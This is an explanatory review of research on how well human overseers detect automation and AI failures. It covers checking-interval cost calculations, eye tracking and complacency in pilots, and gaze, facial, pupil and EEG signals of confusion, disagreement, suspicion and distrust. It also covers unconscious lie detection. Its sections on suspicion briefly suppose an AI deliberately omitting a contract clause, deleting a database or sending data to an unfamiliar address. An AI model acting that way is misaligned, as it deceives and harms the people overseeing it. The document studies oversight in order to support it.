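Suppose an automatic controller in a factory fails once every 50 hours on average. Each minute of unnoticed failure wastes $120 of product, and each check takes $0.50 worth of attention from other work. If the operator checks at regular intervals, a failure lasts half an interval on average before the next check. Checking every ten minutes costs $3 an hour in attention, and the expected loss from failures is 1/50 × 5 × $120, or $12 an hour. The table compares this with other intervals, and with a controller that fails once every 200 hours.

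| Time between checks | Cost of checking, per hour | Expected loss, per hour (one failure in 50 hours) | Total (one failure in 50 hours) | Total (one failure in 200 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | $15.00 | $2.40 | $17.40 | $15.60 |
| 5 minutes | $6.00 | $6.00 | $12.00 | $7.50 |
| 10 minutes | $3.00 | $12.00 | $15.00 | $6.00 |
| 20 minutes | $1.50 | $24.00 | $25.50 | $7.50 |

In general, the checking interval with the lowest average cost is √(2k/fc), where k is the cost of a check, f is the number of failures per minute and c is the cost per minute of an unnoticed failure. This gives five minutes for the first controller and ten for the second. An operator who checks every ten minutes is therefore complacent with the first controller but not with the second, even though the two gaze recordings might be identical. An analyst can't establish complacency from a gaze recording without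 also knowing something about the system.

For someone who reviews separate outputs, the calculation is simpler. If one output in 200 contains a flaw that would cost $1,000, a check that reliably finds it is worth up to $5 of the reviewer's time per output.

These calculations assume a known failure rate, which is a strong assumption for a new or recently updated system. The factory example also assumes that losses build up steadily. If a failure became irreversible after three minutes, checking every five minutes would often catch it too late, whatever the average cost.

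Both examples assume that every check catches the failure. If the factory operator looks every five minutes but notices a failure on only half of those looks, it will last 7.5 minutes on average rather than 2.5. The expected loss triples to $18 an hour, even though the operator is looking as often as the standard requires.

Some gaze measures are easier to compare with such a standard than others. Mumaw and Billman (2023), in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, review those used in aviation, including the percentage of time a pilot's eyes spend on each display and the time between looks at the same display, which they call neglect latency. Neglect latency is more useful for detecting complacency, because the percentage doesn't show how long a display goes unchecked. An operator who glances at a display for three seconds every minute spends 5 per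 cent of an hour looking at it, and so does one who watches it for the first three minutes and then ignores it for 57.

### What pilots and controllers looked at

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) ran two experiments with experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed arrangement in which pilots and controllers share decisions. The controllers had an automated aid for handling conflicts between aircraft. They performed better and had a lower workload when the aid was reliable, but when it was imperfect, they were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

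This suggests that the aid had replaced some of the controllers' own checking, but performance alone can't show where their attention went. Eye tracking provides more direct evidence. Merritt and colleagues report an experiment in which operators who missed automation errors looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated process than operators who caught them. Two other experiments had similar results. However, these differences between groups don't show how accurately a gaze recording could identify a complacent operator.

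A study of airline pilots gives a better idea of what such a recording would reveal about individuals. Mumaw and Billman describe the study, which Mumaw ran earlier with Sarter and Wickens (2007). Twenty pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator in which the researchers had planted automation problems. The pilots watched basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than the indicators showing what the automation was set to do.

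In one of the planted problems, the autopilot was in a vertical-navigation mode called VNAV ALT, in which the aircraft would not begin its descent at the planned point. A small label on the display showed the mode. Four of the 20 pilots made sure the aircraft was in the correct mode before that point. Of the other 16, nine looked at the label but did nothing about the wrong mode, and seven apparently never looked at it.

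The four successful pilots presumably looked at the label too. If so, 13 pilots looked and only four of them acted. A monitoring system that counted any look as a check would have correctly flagged the seven pilots who didn't look, but it would have passed the other nine of the 16 who were about to miss their descent.

Some of those nine pilots may not have registered which mode the label showed. Others may have read it correctly without knowing what the mode would do, and many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and couldn't explain why. Calling the nine complacent would therefore be a mistake. They needed a clearer display or a better understanding of the autopilot, and telling them to look more often probably wouldn't have helped.

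### Looking without seeing

Mumaw and Billman argue that a gaze recording shows where people look, not what they take in. For a look to prevent an error, the operator has to pay attention to what they are looking at, notice the relevant detail, understand what it implies and then act. The eye tracker records only the look, and any of the later steps can fail.

Casner and Schooler, cited by Mumaw and Billman, found that pilots' minds sometimes wandered while their eyes were on the instruments. A pilot may also be looking at one display while trying to understand a complicated radio message.

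Even people who are concentrating hard can miss something in plain view if they aren't expecting it, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, almost half of the viewers following part of the action in a video could miss an unexpected event, such as a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. Mumaw and Billman suggest that something similar happened before the crash of Spanair flight 5022, when a visual check of the wing flaps failed to reveal that they were in the wrong position for take-off.

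Merritt and colleagues cite two experiments that also support their argument. Researchers tried to reduce complacency by moving the automated task to the centre of the display, where it would be easier to see, but the operators were still complacent.

In *Predicting Inattentional Blindness with Pupillary Response in a Simulated Flight Task*, Kennedy (2021) asked whether pupil size could reveal whether a person notices an unexpected object. Gaze had not revealed this in earlier experiments, where people who missed the object looked at it for about as long as people who noticed it. Since mental effort widens the pupil, Kennedy expected people with wider pupils to be more likely to notice.

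Sixty people who were not commercial pilots each flew or monitored the last five minutes of a landing in a NASA simulator. One group controlled both speed and direction, a second steered while the automation controlled the speed, and a third only watched the automation for deviations. About ten seconds before touchdown, a truck drove onto the runway. Kennedy had planned its path to cross the point where people would naturally be looking. The screens went blank just before the aircraft would have hit the truck, and a questionnaire then asked participants whether they had seen anything on the runway.

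Twelve of the 20 people who only watched missed the truck, compared with eight of the 20 who flew manually and four of the 20 who shared control with the automation. Only the difference between the watching and shared-control groups was statistically reliable. The result seems to conflict with the idea that complacency requires competing tasks, because the group with the most misses had nothing to do except watch. However, the truck wasn't a failure of the automation, and that group was told to watch the aircraft's speed and path.

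Kennedy had usable pupil recordings from 50 participants. Those who noticed the truck had wider pupils than those who didn't, and pupil size distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.694 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.542 to 0.847). The true AUC could therefore be anywhere from barely better than guessing to quite good.

Kennedy concludes that eye tracking might identify periods when an operator is likely to miss something, but the timing of the measurement undermines this conclusion. Kennedy measured the pupils during the eight seconds after the truck began to move, to capture any response to seeing it. That is ample time for the pupil to respond, so the wide pupils may have resulted from noticing the truck. A system that warned operators in advance would have to rely on pupil size before the truck appeared.

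Other explanations are possible too. Kennedy compared the absolute size of participants' pupils, which tend to shrink with age, and the participants were aged 20 to 64. Pupil size was also the only predictor in the analysis. People who only watched the automation reported the lowest workload and missed the truck most often, so narrow pupils may partly have reflected which group a person was in.

Wright and colleagues found no relation between pupil size and noticing in an earlier experiment where people counted how often moving objects touched the edges of a screen. Kennedy suggests that the task was too monotonous to produce one. That may be right, but a lot of oversight is also monotonous, so pupil size may not be related to noticing there either.

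This is all consistent with Mumaw and Billman's argument, which is about where the eyes point. Pupil size would at best add weak evidence about whether someone had noticed an event, and none about whether they understood it.

### Estimating trust and reliance from gaze

Some researchers have tried to use gaze to estimate whether an operator trusts a system too much. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) describes trust as an attitude that researchers have to infer from self-reports, behavior, or physiological signals such as EEG. In the model it uses, relying on a machine is a result of trust and is distinct from trust itself. Frequent checking therefore doesn't rule out trust, since a pilot who trusts the autopilot may still check it every minute because the airline's rules require it.

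Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, tried to detect excessive and insufficient trust from eye movements. Ten people watched a map on which up to ten targets, such as aircraft, appeared and disappeared. When an automated agent judged that a suspicious target was approaching an important area, it displayed an alert that the participant could accept or reject. Each participant did 30 tasks at each of four reliability levels (50, 70, 80 and 90 per cent), and knew the level each time. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after every six tasks, and the researchers estimated the scores in between with a mathematical model of trust.

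Wang and colleagues converted trust to a score out of 100. They labelled trust as excessive if the score was more than 5 per cent above the agent's reliability, and as insufficient if it was more than 5 per cent below. They then trained a classifier to predict these labels from gaze. The most informative features included the time spent in saccades and the ratio of saccade time to fixation time. They suggest that people search the screen more when they distrust the agent and less when they trust it too much.

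The classifier found 88 per cent of the cases of insufficient trust but only 51 per cent of the cases of excessive trust, which would worry a supervisor most. When it did report excessive trust, it was right 84 per cent of the time.

Even these figures may be too high. The researchers used four fifths of the data for training and the rest for testing, and they report no test on people excluded from the training data. The labels also depend heavily on the agent's reliability in each session. A trust score of 70 counts as excessive when the agent is 50 per cent reliable, appropriate at 70 per cent, and insufficient at 80 or 90 per cent. A classifier could therefore do well partly by recognising which session a recording came from, without detecting any change in trust.

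It's also unclear what the labels mean. A questionnaire score of 70 doesn't mean that someone expects the agent to be right 70 per cent of the time. And as the factory example showed, how much an operator should check depends on how serious failures are as well as how often they occur.

Measuring reliance avoids some of these problems, because gaze can show directly whether someone looked at the evidence behind an alarm. In *RelEYEance*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied people monitoring drones with an AI that suggested alarms. They criticise the common practice of judging reliance only by outcomes, because an operator who accepts a correct alarm without checking it gets a good outcome, but the same habit would lead them to accept a false one.

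Wu and colleagues modelled reliance using gaze patterns associated with verifying the AI's suggestions. These patterns distinguished appropriate reliance from relying too much or too little. In a second experiment, the model reliably detected both kinds of inappropriate reliance while people were working. This is probably the most promising use of gaze in this area, because what an eye tracker measures is much closer to whether someone verified an alarm than to whether they trust the AI. But the model can't establish that someone who looked at the evidence would have recognised a false alarm.

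Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, tested whether eye measures could predict if a person's final judgement was right. They recorded the gaze and pupils of 54 people who judged factual claims as true or false, sometimes with correct or incorrect advice from an AI. In a cross-person test, several classifiers that used only these recordings were right about 79 per cent of the time. A program that always predicted "correct" would have done equally well, because about 79 per cent of the participants' judgements were correct. The best AUC across all the trials was 0.62.

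### When a missing look is good evidence

If an operator could only have obtained a piece of information by looking at a particular place, then not looking there means they did not check it. This applies to a mode label or a line of code, because people need sharp central vision to read small text. Not looking is weaker evidence of not checking when the object is large or moving. Mumaw and Billman note that pilots can notice a rapid change in airspeed or altitude from the corner of their eye. A pilot may also hear a colleague read out a value, or find the same information on another display.

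The eye tracker must also have recorded the operator's eyes reliably. In Kennedy's experiment, eight of the 60 participants had more than a fifth of their pupil data missing or unusable. A system that treated gaps in a gaze recording as evidence of neglect would wrongly flag people who had leaned out of the camera's view.

Very short looks can also sometimes show that an operator didn't check properly. A reviewer who looks at a 40-line function for two seconds has time for about eleven fixations at most, which is too few to read it. But no viewing time, however long, guarantees that the reviewer understood the code.

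Evidence that an operator looked at a display is therefore not enough to show that they checked it. Mumaw and Billman suggest that the right control action may be the best evidence, since a pilot who corrects a wrong mode has probably noticed and understood it. An evaluator can also briefly hide a display and ask the pilot for its current value, or ask how a particular mode behaves.

While the automation is working properly, there is nothing to correct, so an operator who checks it carefully and one who ignores it may both do nothing for hours. An eye tracker can tell them apart by showing that one hasn't looked, but it can't show that the careful operator would notice a failure.

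## Can signals show confusion, disagreement or suspicion?

Overseers who notice a problem don't always report it. A reviewer reading an AI's summary of a contract might be confused by one sentence, disagree with another, and suspect that the AI left out a clause on purpose. In each case the reviewer has noticed a possible problem, so their eyes, face or brain activity might show it even if they say nothing. That should make these states easier to detect than errors the reviewer never notices. But detectors of disagreement have done little better than guessing on people they weren't trained on, and the brain signals that researchers link to distrust may mostly reflect surprise.

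### What confusion looks like

The facial movements most often associated with confusion are a lowered brow and tightened eyelids. *Do You (Dis)agree With Me?* (Selim, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) explains such movements with appraisal theory, in which people continually compare what they see with what they expected. A noticeable mismatch can cause mild confusion or frustration, which may show as a furrowed brow. But people also frown when they concentrate, so a reviewer who understands a difficult passage may look confused.

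Gaze is more directly connected to the source of confusion. A reader who finds that a sentence contradicts an earlier one may look at it for longer, return to the earlier sentence, or look back and forth between the two. Selim and colleagues cite several studies that used gaze to predict confusion. However, people also re-read passages that are important or that they missed because their mind wandered. And a reviewer who confidently misunderstands a passage isn't confused, so they may read on as usual.

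The best-known critique of inferring states from faces is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, by Barrett and colleagues (2019). They found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance. But expressions of the same emotion vary between cultures, situations, and people in the same situation. The same movements can also express different emotions, and a scowl often communicates something other than an emotion. The review is about emotions, but the same argument applies to confusion.

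A common reply is that context and a personal baseline make the face more informative. Suppose one reviewer frowns at half of the passages that confuse them and at 5 per cent of the others, while a second reviewer frowns at half of both. The first reviewer is ten times as likely to frown at a confusing passage as at any other, so their frowns are good evidence of confusion, while the second reviewer's are no evidence. A detector fitted to each person could learn this difference, but one trained on both reviewers together would treat their frowns alike. Even a personal detector needs facial movement, however, and many people's faces barely move while they read.

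### Disagreement with an AI's captions

Selim and colleagues studied both faces and gaze in a task that resembles a very simple form of AI oversight. Thirty people looked at 154 photographs, each with a caption of about ten words. The researchers told them that a machine-learning model had written the captions. Half the captions contained one wrong word, such as "orange" for a banana. Each photograph had a correct caption for half the participants and a wrong one for the rest, so differences between the photographs could not explain the results. An eye tracker and a camera recorded participants until they indicated whether they agreed with the caption. They could take as long as they liked, and took 4.75 seconds on average.

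The researchers trained classifiers to predict these answers and scored the classifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

Facial data did not help detect disagreement. The facial classifier scored 0.499 in a cross-person test, and classifiers fitted to each person averaged 0.518. Adding facial data to gaze data gave worse results than gaze alone. In the video samples the researchers watched, most participants kept a neutral expression throughout. A few showed subtle frowns or eyebrow movements on some of the captions they disagreed with.

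This result counts against the reply to Barrett and colleagues, because the context was narrow and the researchers had fitted classifiers to each person. Selim and colleagues suggest that single-word errors were too mild to produce an expression and that their processing may have missed faint expressions. A reviewer who found that an AI had deleted a customer database would probably react more visibly, but many of the errors overseers have to catch are as small as a wrong word.

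Another possible reason is that participants had nobody to signal to. Selim and colleagues based their expectations partly on conversations, where people who disagree tend to hesitate and look away. Someone judging a caption on a screen has less reason to communicate disagreement with their face or eyes.

Gaze did somewhat better. The best general classifier scored 0.570 in a cross-person test, and the personal classifiers averaged 0.684. The second figure is probably too high, because the researchers tried nine set-ups for each person, combining three lengths of recording with three sets of gaze features, and counted only the best score. Individual set-ups averaged between 0.616 and 0.631 across participants.

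Choosing each person's best score out of nine raises the measured accuracy even if the set-ups are equally good. Each person contributed about 136 usable trials, so a classifier with a true accuracy of 0.62 would typically score about 0.04 above or below that by chance. The highest of nine independent scores would, on average, be about 1.5 times that far above the true accuracy, or 0.68. The nine set-ups shared the same trials and many of the same features, so the inflation is probably smaller. Still, much of the apparent gain from tailoring the set-up to each person could be luck.

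Selim and colleagues tested whether each person's best set-up beat their other set-ups, and it did for all 30 people. But this test could hardly have failed, because the best score can't be lower than the others. A fair test would use some of a person's trials to choose the set-up and different trials to score it. Until someone does that, about 0.62 is a safer estimate for a personal gaze detector.

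It is also unclear how much of this depends on eye tracking. Across the group, four gaze features differed reliably between agreement and disagreement: total fixation time, fixation time on the photograph, and the length and duration of the path the eyes took. All four tend to increase with the time a person spends on a caption, so simply recording how long people took to answer might work nearly as well. The evidence for individuals was even weaker, as only seven of the 30 participants had any gaze feature that differed reliably between the two answers.

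### From disagreement to suspicion

Someone can disagree with an output while assuming that the error was innocent, but suspicion involves a question about motive. *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion* (Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield, 2014) defines suspicion as uncertainty, extra mental activity, and a perception that someone may intend harm, all occurring together. The mental activity includes thinking of alternative explanations for whatever doesn't fit. For example, a reviewer who finds that an AI agent's code sends data to an unfamiliar address would be suspicious while considering whether this is routine logging, a mistake or theft.

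Suspicion in this sense differs from distrust because it requires uncertainty. A reviewer who is certain that an agent is malicious distrusts it but is no longer suspicious. According to Bobko and colleagues, distrust can trigger suspicion, and trust inhibits it.

The definition also shows why suspicion is hard to measure from the body. Extra mental activity should produce the usual signs of effort, but a difficult passage would too. No known physiological signal specifically indicates that a person suspects harmful intent. A suspicious reviewer and one working through an honest but complicated argument could therefore have very similar recordings.

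Researchers have so far relied on questionnaires to tell confusion, disagreement and suspicion apart. *The Construct of Suspicion and How It Can Benefit Theories and Models* (2014) introduced an initial self-report measure of suspicion. *Suspicion, Trust, and Automation Final Report* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017) describes a US Air Force research programme that developed separate questionnaires for current suspicion and the general tendency to be suspicious.

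The programme also included a study of suspicion using functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines light through the skull and estimates changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. The researchers also built a camera-based version that doesn't touch the head and would be far more practical in an office. They tested it by restricting blood flow in people's limbs, having them hold their breath, and comparing a demanding multitasking test with rest. These tests can show whether the device detects changes in blood flow and workload, but not whether it can detect suspicion. To separate suspicion from effort, an experiment would need a comparison group that faced an equally puzzling problem with no hint of malice.

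### Pilots under a simulated cyberattack

Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018), in *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, studied pilots whose instruments gave misleading readings. The 22 pilots flew approaches to Munich airport by hand in a simulator. On the way, they had to turn left 3.8 nautical miles before reaching a radio beacon. A needle on the instrument panel points towards the beacon and swings round when the aircraft passes over it.

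For half the pilots, the researchers simulated an attack on the beacon that made the needle swing about 8 nautical miles too early. A pilot who trusted the needle would conclude that they had missed the turn. Each pilot flew the approach once without a warning and once after an air traffic controller told them their aircraft might be under cyberattack. The warning was a false alarm for the other half, whose beacon always worked.

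The researchers measured workload on a scale from 0 to 100. They measured gaze for 25 seconds, starting at the attack or, for the other group, at the equivalent moment.

| Situation | Average workload rating | Share of gaze on navigation instruments | Pilots who turned correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no warning | 24 | 27% | 11 of 11 |
| No attack, false warning | 37 | 23% | 8 of 11 |
| Attack, no warning | 49 | 47% | 4 of 10 |
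| Attack, correct warning | 42 | 39% | 7 of 10 |

Pilots who were attacked without a warning also trusted their systems less, rating them 3.95 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.49 in the other group. Their lower trust, higher workload and greater attention to the affected instruments seem consistent with suspicion.

However, Gontar and colleagues report that the pilots did not consider a cyberattack when trying to solve the problem. Six of the ten unwarned pilots turned too early, and the researchers say that more than half of the group thought they had flown past the beacon. These pilots had noticed something unexpected but were still misled by the false signal. They apparently did not perceive harmful intent, which is the third part of Bobko and colleagues' definition of suspicion. An ordinary fault in the beacon would presumably have drawn their eyes to the same instruments.

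Among pilots who were never attacked, the false warning reduced the share of gaze on basic flying instruments, such as speed and altitude, from 60 to 39 per cent. Among pilots who were attacked without warning, the share was 35 per cent. A supervisor who saw a pilot looking away from these instruments could therefore not have told whether the aircraft was under attack or the pilot was only worried that it might be. The drop after the false warning may not be reliable, because Gontar and colleagues give it a p-value of 0.024 in their results but call it not statistically significant in their discussion.

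The comparisons between the two groups are also uncertain because the pilots differed greatly in experience. Those in the attack group averaged 6,063 flying hours, against 951 in the other group, and experienced pilots may look at their instruments differently. The researchers didn't measure suspicion directly either. They asked about trust only after each flight, when pilots had had time to think about what had gone wrong, so the ratings don't show what anyone believed at the moment of the attack.

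### Does EEG measure distrust?

EEG's precise timing lets an analyst test whether the brain's response within a second of an AI's answer appearing reveals distrust. Hopko and Mehta (2021), in *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation*, reviewed eleven studies that manipulated people's trust in a machine and recorded their brain activity, mostly with EEG. Most varied trust by changing how often the machine was right. People's brains reacted differently to the machine's correct and incorrect answers, and these reactions were related to their trust ratings.

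A less reliable machine is less trustworthy, but it also makes more mistakes and gives more answers that people disagree with. This method cannot show which of these differences caused a change in brain activity.

In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to watch what they believed was a machine-learning algorithm identifying letters. The screen showed an S or an H, followed by the algorithm's answer. The algorithm was right 60 per cent of the time in some blocks and 90 per cent in others. Its errors were obvious. When asked whether the last answer had been right, participants replied correctly at least 93 per cent of the time on average.

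EEG responses differed between the algorithm's errors and its correct answers. About 200 milliseconds after an error appeared, there was a positive response over the front of the head, and its size was about the same for both levels of reliability. A later response, between 500 and 700 milliseconds, was larger for errors by the more reliable algorithm.

Participants also said that they trusted the more reliable algorithm more, yet its errors produced the largest late responses. A designer who interpreted a large late response as distrust would therefore conclude that people distrusted the algorithm they trusted most. Surprise explains the responses better, because an error is more unexpected from an algorithm that is right nine times in ten. Stites and colleagues compare the response to the P300, which is larger for rarer events.

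The size of a person's brain response was a poor indicator of how much they trusted the algorithm. Stites and colleagues tested how three brain responses correlated with trust ratings in each of four blocks, making twelve correlations in total. Only one was significant, at −0.486, with smaller late responses linked to higher trust. The researchers corrected for running four tests on each response but not for examining three responses. Even if no real relationships existed, they had up to about a 14 per cent chance of finding at least one significant correlation. In an earlier experiment that Stites and colleagues had hoped to replicate, de Visser and colleagues found the opposite pattern for a different response, where larger responses were linked to higher trust.

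Roeder, Hoyte and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct brain mechanisms support trust violations, belief integration, and bias*, used a task in which errors were not obvious. They asked 34 people to judge whether faces were real or AI-generated. Participants were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. After each answer, they saw what they believed was an AI's independent judgement, but the researchers had programmed it to disagree with them on a quarter of the trials, regardless of the correct answer.

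When the AI disagreed with the participant, the EEG changed in three stages between 200 and 750 milliseconds after the AI's answer appeared. The AI's accuracy can't explain this, because its answers depended on the participant's choice and not on the face. The response therefore reflects either the disagreement itself or its rarity, since the AI agreed three times as often as it disagreed. In oversight, this response would be most misleading when the overseer was wrong, because a correct answer from the AI would then trigger it.

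Roeder and colleagues found that changes in trust ratings were instead related to EEG activity from before participants gave their own answer, and so before the AI's answer appeared. They suggest that people's confidence in their own judgement helps shape their trust in the AI. The journal's assessment called the study useful but its theoretical framework and design incomplete, partly because the task structure was unclear.

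In *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026) tried to track trust over time. Ten people supervised simulated systems that searched satellite data for troop movements. Each person worked with four systems, one a day, which differed in reliability and in how naturally they explained their decisions. Participants rated their trust in the system on a slider every 30 seconds. The researchers trained a model on each person's EEG, and its predictions had an average correlation of 0.60 with the slider ratings, which corresponds to about 36 per cent of the variation.

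This is closer to a measure of trust than a reaction to a single error is, but there are two reasons for caution. The researchers trained and tested the model on the same people, with trials from each day in both sets, so like Wang and colleagues' gaze classifier, it could have done well partly by identifying which session a recording came from. The model also used the whole recording of a trial to estimate trust at each moment, including EEG from after that moment, which a live monitor would not have. Qin and colleagues say the model could run without this later data, but the accuracy they report is for the version that uses it.

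These studies give better evidence that EEG can detect surprise and disagreement than that it can detect distrust. To tell disagreement from distrust, an experiment would have to vary them independently. People can disagree with a system they trust, assuming the mistake is their own, or agree with an answer from a system they distrust. A brain signal of distrust should appear in the second case but not the first.

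### Compared with a "doubtful" button

If an overseer knows they have doubts, the simplest way to find out is to let them say so. In Selim and colleagues' experiment, participants' answers about the captions were right 88.6 per cent of the time. Even on the generous figure, the gaze detector predicted these answers correctly about 68 per cent of the time. If its mistakes were unrelated to the participants' mistakes, it would have been right about the captions themselves only about 64 per cent of the time. Similarly, Qin and colleagues used 62 electrodes to estimate roughly what participants had reported with a slider.

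A signal could still help when people don't use the button. Selim and colleagues note that frequent requests for feedback can frustrate users and interrupt their work, whereas an eye tracker can run in the background. But false alarms interrupt people too. In an experiment where half the captions contained an error, about three in ten of the personal detector's reports of disagreement were wrong. That share would be much higher if most outputs were acceptable.

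People may also keep quiet about their doubts because they are under pressure to finish or afraid of looking foolish. A signal might then reveal a doubt the overseer chose not to share, which raises questions of privacy and law as well as accuracy. An employer could first try to make reviewers less reluctant to press the button, for example by not counting the extra time against them or by sending doubtful outputs to a second reviewer without naming the first.

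Gaze is perhaps more useful for showing where a doubt arose. A reviewer who has read 300 lines of code may feel that something is wrong without being able to say what. If they press the button to report the doubt, the system could show them or a colleague the lines they went back to most often. The system wouldn't have to infer their state of mind, and showing the wrong lines would only waste a little time.

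The button can't help if the overseer has no doubt, and a detector trained on button presses has the same weakness. When a participant accepted a caption that called a banana an orange, the training data recorded that trial as agreement. Even a detector that learned its task perfectly would therefore classify the trial as agreement and fail to flag the wrong caption.

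## Does the body register a deception that the person misses?

If a deceived overseer has no doubts to report, a sensor could reveal the mistake only if the person's brain or body detected the falsehood without changing their judgement. Psychologists have looked for this mostly in people watching others lie, and more recently in people reading false statements by an AI. Some early results seemed to show it, but most later tests did not. EEG can pick out false statements that readers recognise as false. In an experiment published in 2026, it could not pick out false statements that readers believed, but the researchers recorded too few of these to settle the question.

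### Why the body might react to a lie

People are bad at detecting lies. *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?* (ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney, 2016) puts their average accuracy at 54 per cent, where guessing would give 50. People correctly identify 61 per cent of truths but only 48 per cent of lies, because they tend to assume that others are honest.

The article proposes that people detect more lies than they are aware of. Believing a lie can be dangerous, but accusing someone of lying can damage a relationship or the accuser's reputation. In this theory, people become aware of a lie they have detected only when being deceived would do them more harm than making the accusation. Until then, the detection shows up as a mild threat response. The fingers cool slightly because blood vessels in the skin narrow and carry less warm blood to them.

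The theory only works if the liar gives something away, such as a hesitant voice, pressed lips or a lack of detail, because the body needs a cue to react to.

*Can Ordinary People Detect Deception after All?* (Street and Vadillo, 2017), a commentary on the article, argues that much of the cited evidence doesn't show unconscious detection. In the brain-imaging studies, for example, participants knew that they might be deceived and had to judge who was lying, and some judged every case correctly. Their brain activity may have reflected what they consciously thought. A better test would compare the body's reactions to lies and truths that people believed, because conscious suspicion could not explain a difference between them.

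### People watching liars

One of the best-known claims that people detect lies unconsciously is based on reaction times. In *Some Evidence for Unconscious Lie Detection* (2014), ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney showed people videos of suspects who all denied stealing a $100 bill, though half had stolen it. When asked who was lying, participants were right about as often as chance. The researchers then flashed a suspect's photograph, too briefly for participants to notice, and asked them to sort words such as "deceitful" and "honest" into the categories of lies and truths. Participants were faster when the word matched whether the suspect had lied.

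Franz and von Luxburg reanalysed the data and disputed the conclusion. They tried different cut-off times for deciding whether a suspect had lied, and accuracy stayed close to chance with all of them, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Response Times Do Not Imply Accurate Unconscious Lie Detection*.

A real average difference can be useless for judging a single case. Suppose people take 600 milliseconds on average when the word matches the suspect and 610 when it doesn't, with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds in individual times. With 10,000 trials of each kind, the gap would be about seven times its standard error, so it would almost certainly not be due to chance. But an analyst who treated every time below 605 milliseconds as a match would be right only 52 per cent of the time. In their 2016 article, ten Brinke and colleagues agreed that the reaction-time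 effects were modest.

Ten Brinke and others later measured bodily responses directly. In 2019 they reported that people watching real criminals lie were more aroused, and had narrower blood vessels, than people watching truth-tellers. Lies about a mock crime did not produce this difference. That raises doubt about the 2014 result, because the suspects in those videos were lying about a mock theft. The team also found the reaction in people watching game-show contestants lie about whether they would cooperate for a large prize. People the team trained to notice their own bodily signals became somewhat better at detecting lies.

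Spektrum der Wissenschaft's *Our unconscious instinct for lies* (2023) describes a follow-up experiment in which about 80 students watched 32 videos of game-show contestants and of people appealing for help in finding missing relatives. Half of those making appeals had killed the relative. The students judged about 55 per cent of the videos correctly. Their skin conductance did not rise when they watched lies, but their blood vessels narrowed more. According to the article, the students would have been right about 68 per cent of the time if they had been able to use this reaction.

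An accuracy of 68 per cent is surprisingly high. If the readings for lies and truths followed bell curves of equal width, their averages would have to be almost a full standard deviation apart to allow it. Oddly, skin conductance, which also reflects sympathetic arousal, did not differ at all. Thirty-two videos is also a small sample of liars. If a few of the killers were unusually agitated or unpleasant, viewers might react to that whether or not those people were lying.

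Researchers outside that group have had less success with finger temperature. Van 't Veer, Gallucci and colleagues (2015) fixed their predictions and methods before collecting the data for *Unconscious deception detection measured by finger skin temperature and indirect veracity judgments*. Their 155 participants each watched four three-minute videos of people who were honest or dishonest about their identity. Before the last two, the researchers told participants they would have to judge whether the person was telling the truth.

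Overall, lying had no effect on finger temperature (p = 0.866), but the effect may have depended on whether participants had been warned (p = 0.060). Forewarned participants' fingers were 0.08 °C cooler after watching a liar than after watching a truth-teller, while unwarned participants' fingers were 0.10 °C warmer after watching a liar.

The researchers took this as tentative support for their prediction. For oversight, the result is closer to evidence against it, because an overseer who suspects nothing is like the participants who had no warning. Participants did rate liars as less likeable and trustworthy than truth-tellers, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, so they may have picked up something about the liars that their finger measurements did not reliably reflect.

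Nine years later, Rahal, Siebers and colleagues (2024), in *Your lies don't leave me cold*, did not find even the difference in ratings. They used a thermal camera to measure the fingertip temperature of 95 people watching others tell true or false stories about their social relationships. Temperature did not differ significantly between the two, and if anything it rose during lies. An earlier description of the same data, *Thermal imaging data capturing fingertip temperatures during observations of lies* (2021), reported this rise as significant. The result therefore seems to depend on the analysis, though neither version supports the idea that watching someone lie cools the observer's fingers.

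The ratings in this experiment are more informative than the temperatures. Participants liked and trusted the people they believed to be honest, even when that belief was wrong. This is what we would expect if people who miss a deception don't register it unconsciously either.

The failed tests don't refute the original claim about high-stakes lies. Lies about one's identity or friendships in a laboratory are less frightening to tell than lies about a murder, so the liars may not have given much away, as in the mock-crime videos. But the tests do suggest that the effect, if it exists, depends on visible signs of strain in the liar.

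This makes it a poor model for oversight of AI. A false sentence in an AI's report comes without a trembling voice or pressed lips. It might lack detail or hedge more than a true one, but fluent false text often does neither. The theory's account of *why* detection stays hidden doesn't fit well either. A reviewer who rejects a paragraph by an AI insults nobody, so the information should have little reason to stay out of awareness. (Rejecting it might still annoy colleagues who are waiting for the work.)

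Moi and Shanks (2015), in *Can lies be detected unconsciously?*, found that distracting people after they heard a statement did not make them significantly better at detecting lies than having them judge immediately or think it through. Their two experiments, with 226 people in total, tested the related claim that distraction helps by letting people evaluate the statement unconsciously.

### Predicting whether a partner will keep a promise

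The US intelligence community's research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), also funded a programme to develop tools that use one person's own bodily signals to judge whether someone else can be trusted. IARPA's *Tools for Recognizing Useful Signals of Trustworthiness (TRUST) Program* describes this as high-risk, high-payoff research. In the experiments, volunteers made promises to each other and then decided whether to keep them, while researchers recorded brain activity, bodily signals and behaviour.

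IARPA then offered $25,000 to whoever could best predict from these recordings which promises people would keep. The winning program improved on the agency's own analysis by about 15 per cent, according to Boston University's announcement, *GPN Student-Scott Kuzdeba, Wins IARPA Award!*. A person's heart rate and reaction time were among the most useful predictors of whether their partner would keep a promise.

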